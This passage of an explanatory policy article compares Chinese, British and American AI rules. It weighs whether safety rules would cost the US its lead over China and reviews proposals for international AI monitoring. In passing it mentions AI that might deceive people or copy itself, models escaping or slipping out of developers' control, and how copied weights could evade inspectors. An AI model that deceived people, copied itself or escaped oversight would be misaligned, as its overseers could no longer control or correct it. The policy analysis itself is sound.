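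China's rules are stricter about release but mostly concern other dangers. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, a company needs official clearance before it launches a public chatbot. Article 4 forbids discrimination, false information and content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

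In February 2024, Chinese standards officials issued a technical document describing the assessment. Testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The officials also told developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but set no comparable test for these. Article 2 of the 2023 measures exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public. A Chinese laboratory could therefore test a dangerous model internally without triggering these measures, much as an American one could before the state laws.

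In the King's Speech of July 2024, the British government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models, but no British statute yet does so. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to demand access or stop a release.

### Would binding rules hand China the lead?

Opponents of strict American rules often argue that the rules would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up. How much that matters depends on the size of the American lead. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model and the best open-weight one, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind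 on cyber* (October 2026). American laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so their lead is probably longer than these comparisons suggest.

A three-month lead is short enough to take the argument seriously, but some rules would affect the lead much more than others. Publishing a safety framework takes some staff time and hardly delays research. A 30-day test before release makes customers wait, but engineers can train the next model in the meantime, so the delays need not add up, and the tenth model could still be only 30 days late.

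The delay from Amodei's proposed wait before a new model can help build the next one would grow with each generation. Suppose each generation takes six months and the law adds two. An American developer with a three-month lead would be one month ahead after the first generation and one month behind after the second, if its Chinese rival kept its own pace. The rival might slow down too, since followers can learn from the leader's published work and train on its models' answers. But a government that imposed such a wait alone would risk losing its lead, and the case for an agreement with China is strongest for this kind of rule.

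China also regulates its AI developers, which weakens the claim that only Western companies face rules. Chinese developers have reached their present position while having to seek clearance for public chatbots, which no American law requires. This is only partly reassuring, because China's measures don't cover internal research, where Amodei's wait would apply.

Some safety rules would also protect America's lead in AI. If spies copied a model's weights, a rival could match that model almost immediately. A law requiring every developer to secure its weights properly may therefore do more for America's position than releasing models a few weeks earlier would.

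Foreign open-weight models create a different problem. Suppose American officials block a model in January because it can attack power stations. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind, anyone may be able to download one with the same ability by July or August. An American fine would have little effect on a foreign company with no staff or property in the United States. Congress could forbid American cloud companies to host the model, but it couldn't delete copies on private computers.

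The restriction would still have given electricity companies six months to repair the flaws that the American model had found. Such a delay helps substantially against cyberattacks, because defenders can patch software. It helps less against biological weapons, because developing a vaccine and distributing it to a whole population usually takes longer. The delay provides no benefit if a comparable open-weight model is already available, as may have been the case with the exploit that worried officials in June.

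### What have governments agreed internationally?

Only the governments that host the leading AI developers can reliably inspect how those companies train their models and use them internally, so wider control would require an agreement that includes the United States and China. Finland and Norway, neither of which hosts a leading developer, have proposed an international body to monitor AI. The proposal does not yet oblige any government to admit inspectors or any company to hand over information.

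An international AI regulator would need agreements like those that let the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. It would also find compliance harder to check. Nuclear inspectors can count and weigh uranium, while an AI inspector could count the chips in a large data centre but would have more trouble finding out what they were computing. Someone could also copy a finished model onto a few disks and run it elsewhere.

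After a summit with China in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue between the two countries on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Neither government has announced a limit on training, a required test or a deadline for reporting an incident to the other.

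The incident channel between rival governments could become useful fairly soon, because warning a rival about an escaped model requires much less trust than letting its inspectors into a laboratory. But U.S. officials can only pass on what they know, and no federal statute yet requires a developer to tell them that it has lost control of a model.
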